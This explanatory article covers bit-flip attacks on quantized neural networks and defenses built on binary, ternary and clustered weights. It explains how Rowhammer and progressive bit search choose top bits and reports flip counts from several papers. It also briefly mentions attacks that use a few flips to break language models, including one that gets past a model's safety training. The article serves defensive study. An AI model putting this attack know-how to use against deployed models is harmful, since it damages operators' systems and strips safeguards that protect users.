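# Binary, ternary and clustered weights as defenses against bit-flip attacks on neural networks

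## How weights are stored and how a bit-flip attack works

A bit-flip attack damages a neural network by changing a few of the bits that store its parameters in computer memory, without altering the program or its inputs. Fewer than twenty well-chosen flips among tens of millions of bits can reduce a working image classifier to random guessing, and researchers have since broken large language models with one to three flips. One family of defenses restricts the values that a network's weights may take. Binary weights have two possible values and ternary weights have three. Piece-wise weight clustering pulls a layer's weights toward two values but keeps them in ordinary multi-bit storage. All three are based on the idea that a flip does harm by changing a weight's value, so a network whose weights cannot change much should survive more flips.

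### Weights as eight-bit integers

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and the computer then loads them into memory as data. ResNet-18, an image classifier that appears in most studies of these attacks, has about 11.7 million weights.

Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping one bit can change such a number drastically. In an example from *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. Networks in everyday use often have quantized weights, which are stored as small integers that share a scale factor. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which introduced the standard attack, sets each layer's scale factor to the layer's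 largest weight divided by 127, then divides every weight by that factor and rounds to the nearest integer. Memory holds one 8-bit integer per weight, and the network multiplies by the scale factor when it runs.

Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement. With bits b7 (top) down to b0, the integer is

−128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0.

The top bit, b7, is the only one that subtracts, so it also determines the sign. Flipping b0 changes the integer by 1, while flipping b7 changes it by 128. Since the layer's largest weight is stored as 127, flipping the top bit shifts any weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its layer. *SilentStriker* (2025), an attack on language models, therefore always flips the top bit of an 8-bit weight.

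The GitHub user elliothe logs three such flips in *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the public code for the 2019 attack. The flips are in 8-bit classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is 0.1% accurate.

| Model | Integer before | Integer after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, first flip | 21 (00010101) | −107 (10010101) | 69.50% | 67.54% |
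| ResNet-18, second flip | −1 (11111111) | 127 (01111111) | 67.54% | 59.75% |
| MobileNet-V2, first flip | −41 (11010111) | 87 (01010111) | 71.14% | 0.24% |

The second row is the most instructive. A weight of −1 contributes almost nothing, and one flip makes it the largest positive weight the layer can hold. The third row shows how uneven networks are: MobileNet-V2, a compact model for phones, collapsed after a single flip in an early layer. (The log records 0.238% and the text beside it 0.206%, a difference of no consequence.)

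### Rowhammer

Most of this research relies on Rowhammer to change bits in memory that belongs to another program. Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip restores their charge at regular intervals. When a program accesses one row very many times between two of these refreshes, cells in the neighboring rows leak charge, and some leak enough to change value. A process can therefore alter another program's memory just by reading its own. In *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of their 2014 discovery, Kim, Daly and colleagues report flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A given cell flipped in only one direction, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, and more than 70% of the faulty cells failed in all ten repeated tests. The effect worsens as cells shrink. According to *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms*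 (2021), flipping a bit took 139,000 accesses to a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in the low-power LPDDR4. Manufacturers have built countermeasures into their chips, but *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) notes that other researchers had already shown these to be vulnerable. Real memory still limits which bits an attacker can flip and how many, though studies of bit selection often set this constraint aside.

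### What the attacker knows and wants

The usual threat model assumes an attacker with extensive access to the network. Rakin and colleagues assume the attacker can read all the weights and compute gradients, which measure how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. The attacker also has a small batch of ordinary inputs, 128 images for CIFAR-10 (a ten-class image collection) or 256 for ImageNet, but not the training data or training settings. The attacker doesn't need the correct labels, because the attack uses the undamaged network's own outputs as its reference. Guo and colleagues make the same assumptions for language models, with 200 examples for computing gradients and 100 for checking the result.

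Assuming that an attacker knows a model's weights is reasonable if anyone can download them, but it is a strong assumption for a private model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks relying on this knowledge usually also assume that the memory chip can flip every chosen bit and that the owner will not retrain the model after the attacker has picked the bits. Their own attack avoids all three assumptions by targeting the few parameters that stay in high precision. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not a sufficient defense on its own.

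Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to reduce accuracy to random guessing. A targeted attack makes the model assign some or all inputs to a class the attacker chose, often while it still handles other inputs correctly, which makes the attack harder to notice. Language models have widened the range of goals. *BitHydra* (2025) makes a model generate output up to its maximum length, which wastes the operator's computing resources, and needed one to four flips to do so in three models. PrisonBreak, an attack summarized in *TFL* (2026), gets past a language model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips.

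Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy with no attack, and post-attack accuracy is its accuracy after a stated number of flips. Flip count is how many flips an attack needed to reach its goal on a given model. For untargeted attacks the goal is usually chance accuracy, which Abumandour and colleagues define as the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. They use "attack success rate" for the share of runs that reach chance accuracy, but papers on targeted attacks commonly use the same term for the share of inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

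### Progressive bit search

ResNet-18 in 8-bit form has 93.5 million weight bits, too many to test one by one, let alone in combination. Progressive bit search, the method of Rakin and colleagues, picks one bit at a time:

1. Run the batch through the network and compute the gradient of the loss, the measure of error, with respect to every stored bit.
2. Within each layer, rank the bits by the size of their gradient and take the top one. Flip it only if the flip should raise the loss, meaning a 0 whose gradient is positive or a 1 whose gradient is negative.
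3. Measure the loss with that one flip in place, then undo it. Do the same for every layer.
4. Compare the recorded losses, and make the flip from the layer with the highest loss permanent.
5. Start again from the damaged network, and stop when accuracy hits the target or the flips run out.

This search keeps choosing top bits because of their place value in two's complement. A bit's gradient is the gradient of its weight, times the scale factor, times the bit's place value. Within the same weight, the top bit's gradient is therefore 128 times as large in magnitude as the lowest bit's and twice as large as the second-highest bit's. The direction check in step 2 also matters, because flipping the top bit always lowers a non-negative weight and raises a negative one. If that change would reduce the loss, the attacker gains nothing from flipping the top bit, however sensitive the weight is.

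The gradient gives only the local slope of the loss, so it can be inaccurate for a jump of 128 steps. Steps 3 and 4 therefore try the flips and measure the loss directly. These trials need only one extra pass through the network per layer, and the public code takes about two seconds to choose each bit in ResNet-18. The search is greedy, never reconsidering an earlier choice, and it tests only one candidate per layer, so it may miss a smaller set of flips.

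### The 2019 results

On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues used progressive bit search to cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5% to 0.1% with 13 flips, the median of five runs on different random batches. The floating-point original had an accuracy of 69.8%. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each took 11 flips to break, while AlexNet, an older design with five times as many weights as ResNet-18, took 17. As a control, the team flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, which lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because only one bit in eight is a top bit.

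The damage also depends on which layer the flips hit. In VGG16, another image classifier, 20 flips in the first layer cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that early errors grow as later layers multiply them, but note that in ResNets the attack chooses bits fairly evenly across the layers.

The same paper tested whether storing weights in fewer bits gives protection. The table shows the median number of bit flips, over five runs, needed to push CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% (random guessing gives 10%).

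| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

There is no clear trend, and the spread within a cell is wide: the five runs on 4-bit ResNet-44 took 14, 14, 15, 16 and 50 flips. The quantization formula suggests that this is because going from 8 bits to 4 makes the steps coarser but does not shrink the largest jump. In a 4-bit network, the top bit is worth 8 steps and the largest weight is 7 steps, so flipping the top bit still moves a weight by slightly more than the largest weight in the layer, as it does at 8 bits. The team also tried training ResNet-18 with one bit already flipped in each batch, by analogy with a standard defense against manipulated inputs, but this did not help. They argue that some of the network's 93 million bits will always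 remain vulnerable.

### Ordinary quantized language models

Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as ResNet-18, but this redundancy has not given them the protection that researchers at first expected. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) flipped three bits in an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0%.

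Guo and colleagues then showed that a single flip can be enough. They scored each weight by its gradient times the largest change one flip could make without leaving the layer's normal range of values, and tested the 100 best candidates directly. They tried the attack on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using MMLU and a sentiment classification test. With flips confined to the 8-bit weights, one was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three, five and seven. These are the best of three runs, with accuracy measured on 100 examples, so they show what a lucky or persistent attacker can do rather than the typical outcome. Many of the post-attack accuracies are 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. The scoring requires an exact match with the right answer, and a badly damaged language model may not produce an answer at all,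 whereas a badly damaged image classifier always names some class.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, report higher flip counts than Guo and colleagues. They ran progressive bit search on eight 8-bit language models until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, passed 100, which took between 2 and 18 flips. The difference seems to come mostly from the search method. Liu and Chen also found single top-bit flips that ruin models in the same group. One raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6 to 428,000, and another raised Llama-2-7B's from 5 to about 22,000. They found these bits by tracing collapses under random flips back to individual faults, and progressive bit search had not picked them first. Guo and colleagues saw the same thing on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where their version of the 2019 search needed three flips and their own method needed one. A flip count is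 therefore an upper limit on the number of flips needed to break a model, and a defense tested only against progressive bit search may look stronger than it is.

Liu and Chen suggest that the fatal bits do so much damage because their weights multiply unusually large inputs. A flip changes a layer's output by the change in the weight times the input, and in language models a few input channels carry values far larger than the rest. The fatal bits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B both belonged to weights on the most extreme of their layer's several thousand channels. Random flips seldom change a weight on such a channel enough to matter. When Liu and Chen flipped about 15.5 million random bits in Llama-2-7B, perplexity passed 100 in 1 of 1,000 trials. With a similar number of flips in Qwen2.5-7B, it passed 100 in 34 of 1,000.

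## Binary weights: what one flip can change, and how they are trained

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, however small the weight was. Flipping a binary weight only switches it between +*a* and −*a*, where *a* is the scale factor shared by all weights in the layer. How much this limits the damage depends on how large *a* is compared with everything else the layer adds up.

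### One flip in a weighted sum

Each unit in a layer computes a sum s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the w's are weights and the x's are inputs. If a flip changes wⱼ by Δ, the sum changes by Δ·xⱼ. For simplicity, suppose every input is +1 or −1.

One bit b stores a binary weight as w = a(1 − 2b), so 0 stands for +a and 1 for −a. A flip in either direction changes the unit's sum by 2a. The largest possible sum is n·a, when all n terms have the same sign, so one flip changes the sum by 2/n of its maximum. Each class score in the last layer of ResNet-20 has 64 inputs, so one flip would change it by 2/64, or 3.1%, of its maximum.

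Now suppose the same 64 weights are 8-bit integers with an average size of 10 steps. The maximum sum is about 640 steps, and a top-bit flip moves it by 128, or 20%. For n weights with an average size of m steps, the share is 128/(n·m). This is 64/m times the binary share regardless of n, so at m = 10 the 8-bit flip has 6.4 times the relative effect.

Comparing either kind of flip with the maximum sum understates its effect, because real sums are rarely near the maximum. If the 64 terms had random signs, a typical sum would be about √64 = 8 times the size of one term, which is 8a for the binary unit and 80 steps for the 8-bit one. Cancelling the binary sum takes four well-chosen flips, while a single top-bit flip of 128 steps is enough to reverse the sign of the 8-bit sum.

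The result is sensitive to the assumed figure of 10 steps. Quantization always stores the layer's largest weight as 127, so m falls as that weight grows relative to the rest. In a layer of 100,000 normally distributed weights, the largest would be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero and the average size would be 0.8 standard deviations, which makes m about 23. The flip then moves the sum by 9% of its maximum, under three times the binary figure. For m to be 10, the largest weight must be nearly 13 times the average size, which a few outliers can produce. If m reached 64, binary weights would have no advantage.

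The attacks themselves suggest that most of the damage does come from small weights making large jumps. He (2020), in *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System*, a doctoral dissertation, plotted the weights that progressive bit search changed in five attacks on ResNet-20 and five on VGG-11, another image classifier. Most of them started close to zero and ended far from it. *ZeBRA* (2021), a later attack that needs no real data, describes the typical case as a zero that becomes ±128. (In two's complement a zero can only become −128. The positive jump starts from −1, which becomes 127.)

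The other big assumption is that inputs are +1 or −1. A network with binary weights usually keeps real-valued inputs to each layer, so a flip moves the sum by 2a·xⱼ. If an input is ten times its usual size, flipping its weight moves the sum ten times as far, and if the input is zero, the flip does nothing. Progressive bit search favors weights on large inputs because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. Binary activations remove this weakness by limiting the inputs to two values.

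The number of inputs cancels out in a comparison of the two formats, but it still affects how much harm a binary flip does. A filter in ResNet-20's first layer has only 27 weights, for a 3-by-3 patch in three color channels, so one flip moves its sum by 7.4% of the maximum. A filter in the last group of layers has 576 weights, so one flip moves its sum by only 0.35% of the maximum. Filters also reuse each weight at every position in the image, so one flip distorts an entire output map. The larger effect in small filters is one reason to expect early layers to remain the weak point after binarization, as they often are in 8-bit networks.

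Binary weights help less against random faults, because only one in eight bits of an 8-bit network is a top bit, while every bit of a binary network is. A random flip moves an 8-bit weight by about 32 steps on average (255/8), roughly three times a typical weight of 10. A binary flip always moves the weight by twice its size.

The derivation covers only flips in the stored signs, not flips in the scale factor *a*, which stays in high precision and multiplies every weight in the layer.

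### How binarization-aware training works

Replacing each weight of a finished network with its sign usually ruins the network, so it has to learn with binary weights from the start. Researchers first developed binarization-aware training to shrink models. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, proposed it as a defense. During training the computer keeps an ordinary real-valued copy of every weight, and each training step uses that copy as follows:

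1. Compute the layer's scale factor *a* as the average absolute value of its real-valued weights.
2. Replace each real-valued weight with +a or −a, according to its sign, and run the batch through the network with these binary values.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each binary weight.
4. Apply that gradient to the real-valued copy, as if the binary and the real-valued weight were the same number.

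Written out, the binary weight is

w_b = mean(|W|) · sign(w),

and in the backward direction ∂L/∂w is simply set equal to ∂L/∂w_b. Step 4 is a deliberate fiction, known as the straight-through estimator. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the weights would never move. Earlier versions of the trick also cut off the gradient for real-valued weights that had grown too large. He and colleagues dropped that rule and credit the scale factor with making it unnecessary. When training ends, only the signs and one scale factor per layer remain, and the real-valued copies can go.

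The average absolute value is a sensible scale factor in step 1 because it keeps the binary weights closest to the real-valued ones. Minimizing the sum of (w − a·sign(w))² is the same as minimizing the sum of (|w| − a)², which is smallest when *a* is the mean of |w|.

Suppose a layer has four real-valued weights, 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.18. Their average absolute value is 0.15, so the network runs with the binary weights 0.15, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.15. If the third weight has a gradient of 0.5, the others have none, and the learning rate is 0.1, the third real-valued weight drops by 0.05 to −0.03. This small update changes its sign, so in the next step the network runs with a third weight of about −0.15, as it would after a bit flip.

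Such sign changes are common. According to He's dissertation, a single update of a binary ResNet-20 flips about 300 weights, or roughly one in 900, even at a learning rate of 0.001. He draws two explanations for the defense from this: binary weights have no near-zero values for an attacker to inflate, and training exposes the network to a steady stream of flips, so it learns to work despite them.

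The first explanation is the arithmetic above. The second is plausible, but the dissertation has no experiment that separates it from the first, such as a comparison of flip counts between binary networks that saw many sign changes during training and ones that saw few. It also fits poorly with the same author's finding, described below, that training on deliberately chosen flips made a network easier to break.

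### The 2020 results

He and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with two networks, ResNet-20 (about 270,000 weights) and VGG-11 (about 9.8 million). They ran progressive bit search with 256 training images until accuracy fell below 11%, and averaged the flip counts over five runs. Their abstract gives the result as 19.3 times more flips for ResNet-20 and 480.1 times more for VGG-11. The full numbers are in He's dissertation:

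| Bits per weight | ResNet-20 clean accuracy | ResNet-20 flip count | VGG-11 clean accuracy | VGG-11 flip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91.84% | 28.0 | 90.01% | 16.4 |
| 6 | 92.21% | 29.3 | 90.23% | 20.6 |
| 4 | 91.33% | 40.8 | 88.26% | 49.3 |
| 1 (binary) | 88.36% | 541.2 | 88.00% | 7,874 |

Most of the gain comes from the step to 1 bit, in the last row. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the flip count by 1.5 in ResNet-20 and 3 in VGG-11, while going from 4 bits to 1 multiplies it by 13 and 160. This fits the arithmetic, at least in direction. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight still changes it by slightly more than the largest weight in the layer, and the typical weight is much smaller than that. The gap between the typical and largest weights disappears only at 1 bit.

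The smaller jump doesn't explain the size of the gain nearly as well. If flip counts rose in proportion to the shrinking jump, binary weights would require perhaps 3 to 6 times as many flips, not 19 or 480. Flip counts need not scale that way, since errors grow or fade as they pass through later layers, but something besides the size of one jump must also matter. He suggests that the larger VGG-11 benefits more because binarization regularizes it, which limits overfitting.

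The ratios also depend on which 8-bit network serves as the baseline. The 8-bit networks in the table were trained with rounded weights (quantization-aware training). When He instead rounded the weights after ordinary training, the 8-bit ResNet-20 broke after an average of 11.2 flips and the VGG-11 after 56.6. Against these baselines, the ratio for ResNet-20 rises to 48, which is 2.5 times the ratio in the table, and the ratio for VGG-11 falls to 139, which is lower by a factor of about 3.5.

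### Later papers report far smaller gains

Four of the 2020 paper's five authors later worked on *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defense that binarizes a network's activations as well as its weights. For comparison, *RA-BNN* also tests networks with only binary weights, which are much easier to break than the 2020 networks. All the results in this table are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

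| Network | 8-bit flip count | Binary-weight flip count | Ratio | Clean accuracy, 8-bit to binary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 28.0 | 541.2 | 19.3 | 91.84% to 88.36% | He |
| VGG-11 | 16.4 | 7,874 | 480.1 | 90.01% to 88.00% | He |
| ResNet-20 | 20 or 28 | 89 | 4.5 or 3.2 | 91.71% or 92.7% to 89.01% | Rakin and colleagues, *RA-BNN* |
| Small VGG | 34 | 48 | 1.4 | 93.47% to 92.30% | Rakin and colleagues, *RA-BNN* |
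| ResNet-18 | 17 | 157 | 9.2 | 93.74% to 93.70% | Rakin and colleagues, *RA-BNN* |

(The two baselines for ResNet-20 come from different tables in the same paper.) The result of 89 flips is cited to the 2020 paper, which itself reports 541. This discrepancy was already in the preprint, Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), *RA-BNN*, which lists 89 flips at 89.01% accuracy. The preprint also puts the 2020 paper's gain at only 4 to 28 times, although the 2020 abstract gives 19.3 and 480.1 times.

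One possible cause is that He et al. averaged five runs, while the RA-BNN team ran the attack three times and reported the best round for the attacker. Reporting the best round would lower the flip counts, but not by much. He et al.'s five runs on the binary ResNet-20 had a standard deviation of 49.8 flips, so the best of three such runs would typically be around 500.

The RA-BNN team's binary-weight networks end at 10.86% to 10.99% accuracy, which implies the same stopping threshold of 11%. The attacker's images differ slightly, since He drew them from the training set and the RA-BNN team assumed a batch of correctly labeled test images. This difference is unlikely to explain the sixfold gap, because batches of 16 to 256 images all worked in the dissertation's comparison on ResNet-18, and larger batches were not consistently better.

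Layers left in higher precision don't explain why the small VGG gains so little. Many binary networks keep the first and last layers in higher precision to protect accuracy, and an attacker could then target an 8-bit first layer. But the small VGG takes 37.38 megabits in 8-bit form and 4.66 with binary weights, almost exactly one eighth, which leaves no room for an 8-bit layer. ResNet-18 shrinks by the same factor. He's networks don't seem to differ on this point. The dissertation plots the weights of ResNet-20's first layer in binary form, and in the public code from elliothe the binary version replaces the modules that otherwise quantize the layers.

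Network size doesn't explain the gap either. The small VGG has about 4.7 million weights, half as many as VGG-11 but 17 times as many as ResNet-20, and it gained the least of all. This is evidence against He's suggestion that larger networks benefit more from binarization. ResNet-20 appears in both sets of experiments and still shows the sixfold difference.

The later attack, in the RA-BNN comparison, seems to have been somewhat stronger. Both sources report a ResNet-20 with clustered weights and a clean accuracy of 90.02%, which may well be the same trained network. The attack on it needed an average of 58.8 flips in the dissertation and 42 in the RA-BNN comparison, a factor of 1.4 fewer. The number of flips for the 8-bit baseline fell by the same factor, from 28 to 20. If the stronger attack also accounts for a factor of 1.4 on the binary network, a factor of about 4 remains.

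Differences in training may explain the rest. For the small VGG and ResNet-18, RA-BNN followed another group's recipe for a rotated binary neural network, which rotates the weight tensors before taking their signs and replaces the straight-through estimator with a smooth function that gradually sharpens into the sign function. This recipe is better for accuracy, and the binary ResNet-18 lost only 0.04 points, but it may also produce networks that depend more heavily on particular weights. This explanation is weaker for ResNet-20, because RA-BNN attributes that row to the 2020 method. Still, the row's clean accuracy is 89.01%, so it is not the network in He's table, which had 88.36%. Settling the question would take an experiment that trains one architecture both ways and attacks both versions with the same code, and none has been published.

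Long attacks are also harder to interpret than short ones. He's flip counts for the 2019 attack include any bit that the search flipped and later flipped back. This happened in only one of 60 runs of 10 or 20 flips on 8-, 6- and 4-bit ResNets, but it could happen more often over thousands of flips. A greedy search that makes 7,874 choices also has many chances to miss a shorter route. The VGG-11 figure is therefore the weakest evidence in the table, though it is the most impressive result.

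Binary weights raised the number of flips an attack needed in all five comparisons, so the direction of the effect is well supported. A defender should plan on the later results of 48 to 157 flips, because an attacker will use the stronger attack and a new binary network may not resemble the 2020 ones. The RA-BNN paper says that hundreds of flips can still reduce some networks with binary weights to random guessing.

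### Does training on adversarial flips help?

For manipulated inputs the standard defense is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already altered. He and colleagues tried the equivalent for weights. At each step they ran the bit-flip attack on the current network, then trained on a sum of two losses, one for the intact weights and one for the weights with the attack's flips in place:

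loss = L(x; B) + α · L(x; B + B_attack)

Here B is the set of weight bits, B_attack is the change the attack made, held fixed during the update, and α sets how much the damaged network counts.

The defense didn't work. The resulting 8-bit ResNet-20 had a clean accuracy of 87.72%, four points below the undefended network. It broke after an average of 9.6 flips (standard deviation 6.6), compared with 28.0 for the undefended network. The 2019 attempt to train ResNet-18 with one flipped bit per batch had not helped either.

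According to He et al., a network can learn to resist an attack on an image because the attack finds roughly the same alteration each time. An attack on the weights could choose from an enormous number of damaging combinations of bits, and the greedy search returns only one of them. The network learns to survive that combination, but the next attacker can still use the others.

In *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) cite the negative result of He and colleagues but report that training on adversarial flips improves robustness significantly. They were working on chips that save energy by running at low voltage, which causes random bit errors, and wanted networks that tolerate both random and deliberate flips.

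Their training objective has nearly the same form, a weighted sum of the loss on intact weights and the loss on damaged ones. But they choose the flips together rather than one at a time, within a budget set as a percentage of all the weight bits and with at most one flip per weight. (For an 8-bit ResNet-20, a budget of 0.01% would be about 216 flips.) Starting from some random flips, the procedure moves all the weights at once in the direction that raises the loss and rounds them back to integers. It then keeps only the changes that fit the budget, preferring the weights that moved furthest and flipping only the highest bit that changed in each. It accepts a step only if the loss rises. The network therefore trains against a large, different set of flips each time, which partly answers He's objection that one greedy combination is too few.

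Stutz and colleagues also clip the weights to a narrow range, such as −0.15 to 0.15, before quantization. By the arithmetic above, clipping should help even without adversarial training. It removes the outliers that stretch the 8-bit scale, so a typical weight spans more steps and a 128-step jump is smaller relative to it. If clipping brought the largest weight down to twice the average, a top-bit flip would move a weight by about twice the average size, the same as in a binary network. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the group, credits the improvement in its abstract to a combination of robust quantization, clipping and training on random or adversarial errors, so the abstract leaves open how much the adversarial flips contribute.

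The two groups also measured different things. He et al. counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 11%. Stutz et al. measured the worst test error an attacker could cause within a fixed budget of flips, and a network can do better on one measure without doing better on the other. Stutz et al. also report that their attack is very sensitive to its settings. This is a reason for caution about the positive result, because a badly tuned attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.

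The failure of adversarial weight training that He and colleagues report is convincing for the method they tried, which used greedy flips without clipping on one small network. Their explanation implies that no feasible form of such training could work. Stutz and colleagues give a reason to doubt that, though their results don't isolate adversarial training as the cause.

He and colleagues also tested pruning, reasoning that an attacker can't flip a weight that has been removed. They added a penalty that shrank most of ResNet-20's weights toward zero. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 88.11% and broke after only 6.8 flips. Pruning leaves fewer terms in each sum, so n in 128/(n·m) falls and each flip moves a larger share of the total. He and colleagues similarly interpret the result to mean that each surviving weight matters more to the network, and the attacker needs to flip only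 a few.

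## Piece-wise weight clustering

Piece-wise weight clustering moves the weights in each layer away from zero, toward one positive and one negative value. Pruning, which moves weights toward zero, made ResNet-20 easier to break. He et al. proposed clustering alongside binarization in 2020 and describe it as a relaxation of binarization. Every weight keeps its eight bits, so the network can preserve some of the differences between weights that binarization removes.

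### The penalty

Clustering adds a second term to the training loss. In the form that *ZeBRA* gives, the network minimizes

loss = L + λ · Σ ( ‖W⁺ − mean(W⁺)‖ + ‖W⁻ − mean(W⁻)‖ ).

L is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over the layers. W⁺ is a layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative ones. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squared distances, and λ is the clustering coefficient. The example in elliothe's public code sets λ to 0.001, and several later tests use the same value.

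The four weights in the binarization example were 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.18. The positive weights average 0.16 and the negative ones −0.14. The penalty pulls 0.30 down and 0.02 up, and it pulls −0.10 and −0.18 toward each other. If the penalty acted alone, the weights would become 0.16, −0.14, 0.16 and −0.14. The penalty always pulls weights near zero outward, toward the average of the weights with the same sign, so the usual bell-shaped distribution of weights splits into two humps.

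Squaring the two norms would give a penalty with the same minimum but a different strength. With plain norms, the pull on a weight is λ times its distance from the mean, divided by the norm of the whole group's deviations from that mean. For 10,000 positive weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, that norm is 5, so the pull on a weight one standard deviation from the mean is 0.01λ. With squared norms it is 0.1λ, ten times as strong. Anyone reimplementing the defense therefore has to know which version a published λ was used with.

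The code's instructions also warn against clustering a binary network. Such a network already has only two weight values per layer, and the penalty would presumably make it harder for the real-valued copies of the weights used in training to cross zero and change sign.

### What clustering changes about a flip

Flipping the top bit of a weight in a clustered layer still changes it by 128 steps, but most of the other weights are now nearly as large as the layer's maximum of 127. A weight at 100 steps becomes −28, a change of 1.28 times a typical weight. In an ordinary layer, the same flip changes a weight by 12.8 times the typical size if the weights average 10 steps in size, and by 5.6 times if they average 23. For a unit with 64 inputs of +1 or −1, one flip moves the sum by 2% of its maximum in the clustered layer, compared with 20% in the ordinary layer that averages 10 steps.

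In the four-weight example, the weight 0.02 is 8 steps before clustering. Flipping its top bit gives −120 steps, or about −0.28, so a weight that had almost no effect becomes nearly as large in magnitude as any in the layer. After clustering, the same weight is 0.16, or 127 steps, and the flip turns it into −1 step. Nearly zeroing a weight does much less harm than creating a huge one.

Near-zero weights are therefore the attacker's best targets, and clustering defends the network by reducing their number. Attack data support the focus on top bits. *DeepNcode* (2024) pooled the results of three bit-flip attacks on 8-bit networks and found that they flipped the top bit in 80.4% of the 158,310 weights they changed.

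In practice, clustered networks have done worse than binary ones, although by this arithmetic a perfectly clustered layer should do better. Its average weight is well above 64 steps, the point at which the two formats should perform equally well.

### Results against untargeted attacks

In the *RA-BNN* comparison, Rakin and colleagues list 42 flips for a clustered ResNet-20 and 20 for the undefended 8-bit network. Clean accuracy was 90.02% with clustering and 91.71% without it. That is a gain of 2.1 times, and the flip counts in He's dissertation give the same ratio, even though the two sources disagree by a factor of six about binary weights. (Against the other 8-bit baseline in the *RA-BNN* paper, the gain would shrink to 1.5 times.)

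*ZeBRA* tested clustering against a stronger attack, which generates artificial images that match the statistics stored in the network's normalization layers and can generate new batches until one works well. The paper trained clustered versions of ResNet-20 at several bit widths and clustering coefficients, and attacked them with both the standard search and its own.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Standard search | ZeBRA |
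|---|---|---|
| Undefended, average of 8-, 6- and 4-bit | 23.8 flips | 11.6 flips |
| Clustered, average over settings | 38.7 flips | 22.4 flips |

Clustering multiplied the number of flips needed to break a network by 1.6 for the standard search and by 1.9 for ZeBRA. But ZeBRA, which uses better attack images, broke the clustered networks with about as many flips as the standard search needed for undefended ones. The standard search's averages are rough because about a quarter of its trials on undefended CIFAR-10 networks did not finish within the 50-flip limit.

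In the same experiments, clustering lowered the 8-bit network's clean accuracy from 92.41% to 92.06%, 91.64% and 91.06% as the coefficient rose from zero to 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. It raised the 4-bit network's accuracy from 87.59% to as much as 90.23%, probably because of rounding. Four bits leave only seven positive steps, so an ordinary layer rounds many of its small weights to zero, while a clustered layer has fewer small weights to round. The benefit may depend on the network's low accuracy without clustering, because He's 4-bit ResNet-20 reached 91.33% without it.

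### Results against attacks on chosen images

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*. The attacker wants the network to put one chosen image in a chosen wrong class while other images keep their correct labels. Their own attack, TA-LBF, changes only the last-layer weights that feed the image's true class and the target class. It treats every bit in those weights as a yes-or-no variable and solves for a small set of flips within a set limit.

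They ran it and five other attacks against 8-bit networks with and without clustering (coefficient 0.001). Clustering lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and from 69.50% to 63.62% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The table gives the average number of flips, with the share of successful attacks in parentheses.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, clustered | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, clustered |
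|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-LBF | 5.6 (100%) | 18.9 (100%) | 7.4 (100%) | 51.1 (100%) |
| T-BFA (gradient-guided bit search) | 9.9 (98.7%) | 45.5 (98.6%) | 24.6 (79.3%) | 273.6 (90.1%) |
| Gradient descent | 26.8 (99.8%) | 52.8 (100%) | 18.5 (100%) | 107.6 (100%) |
| Fault sneaking | 185.5 (98.9%) | 246.1 (98.6%) | 441.2 (99.7%) | 729.9 (99.5%) |
| Bit trojan | 246.7 (97.3%) | 254.2 (52.3%) | 577.4 (99.9%) | 1,184 (81.8%) |
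| Retraining the last layer | 1,508 (100%) | 1,894 (99.5%) | 277,424 (100%) | 762,268 (92.2%) |

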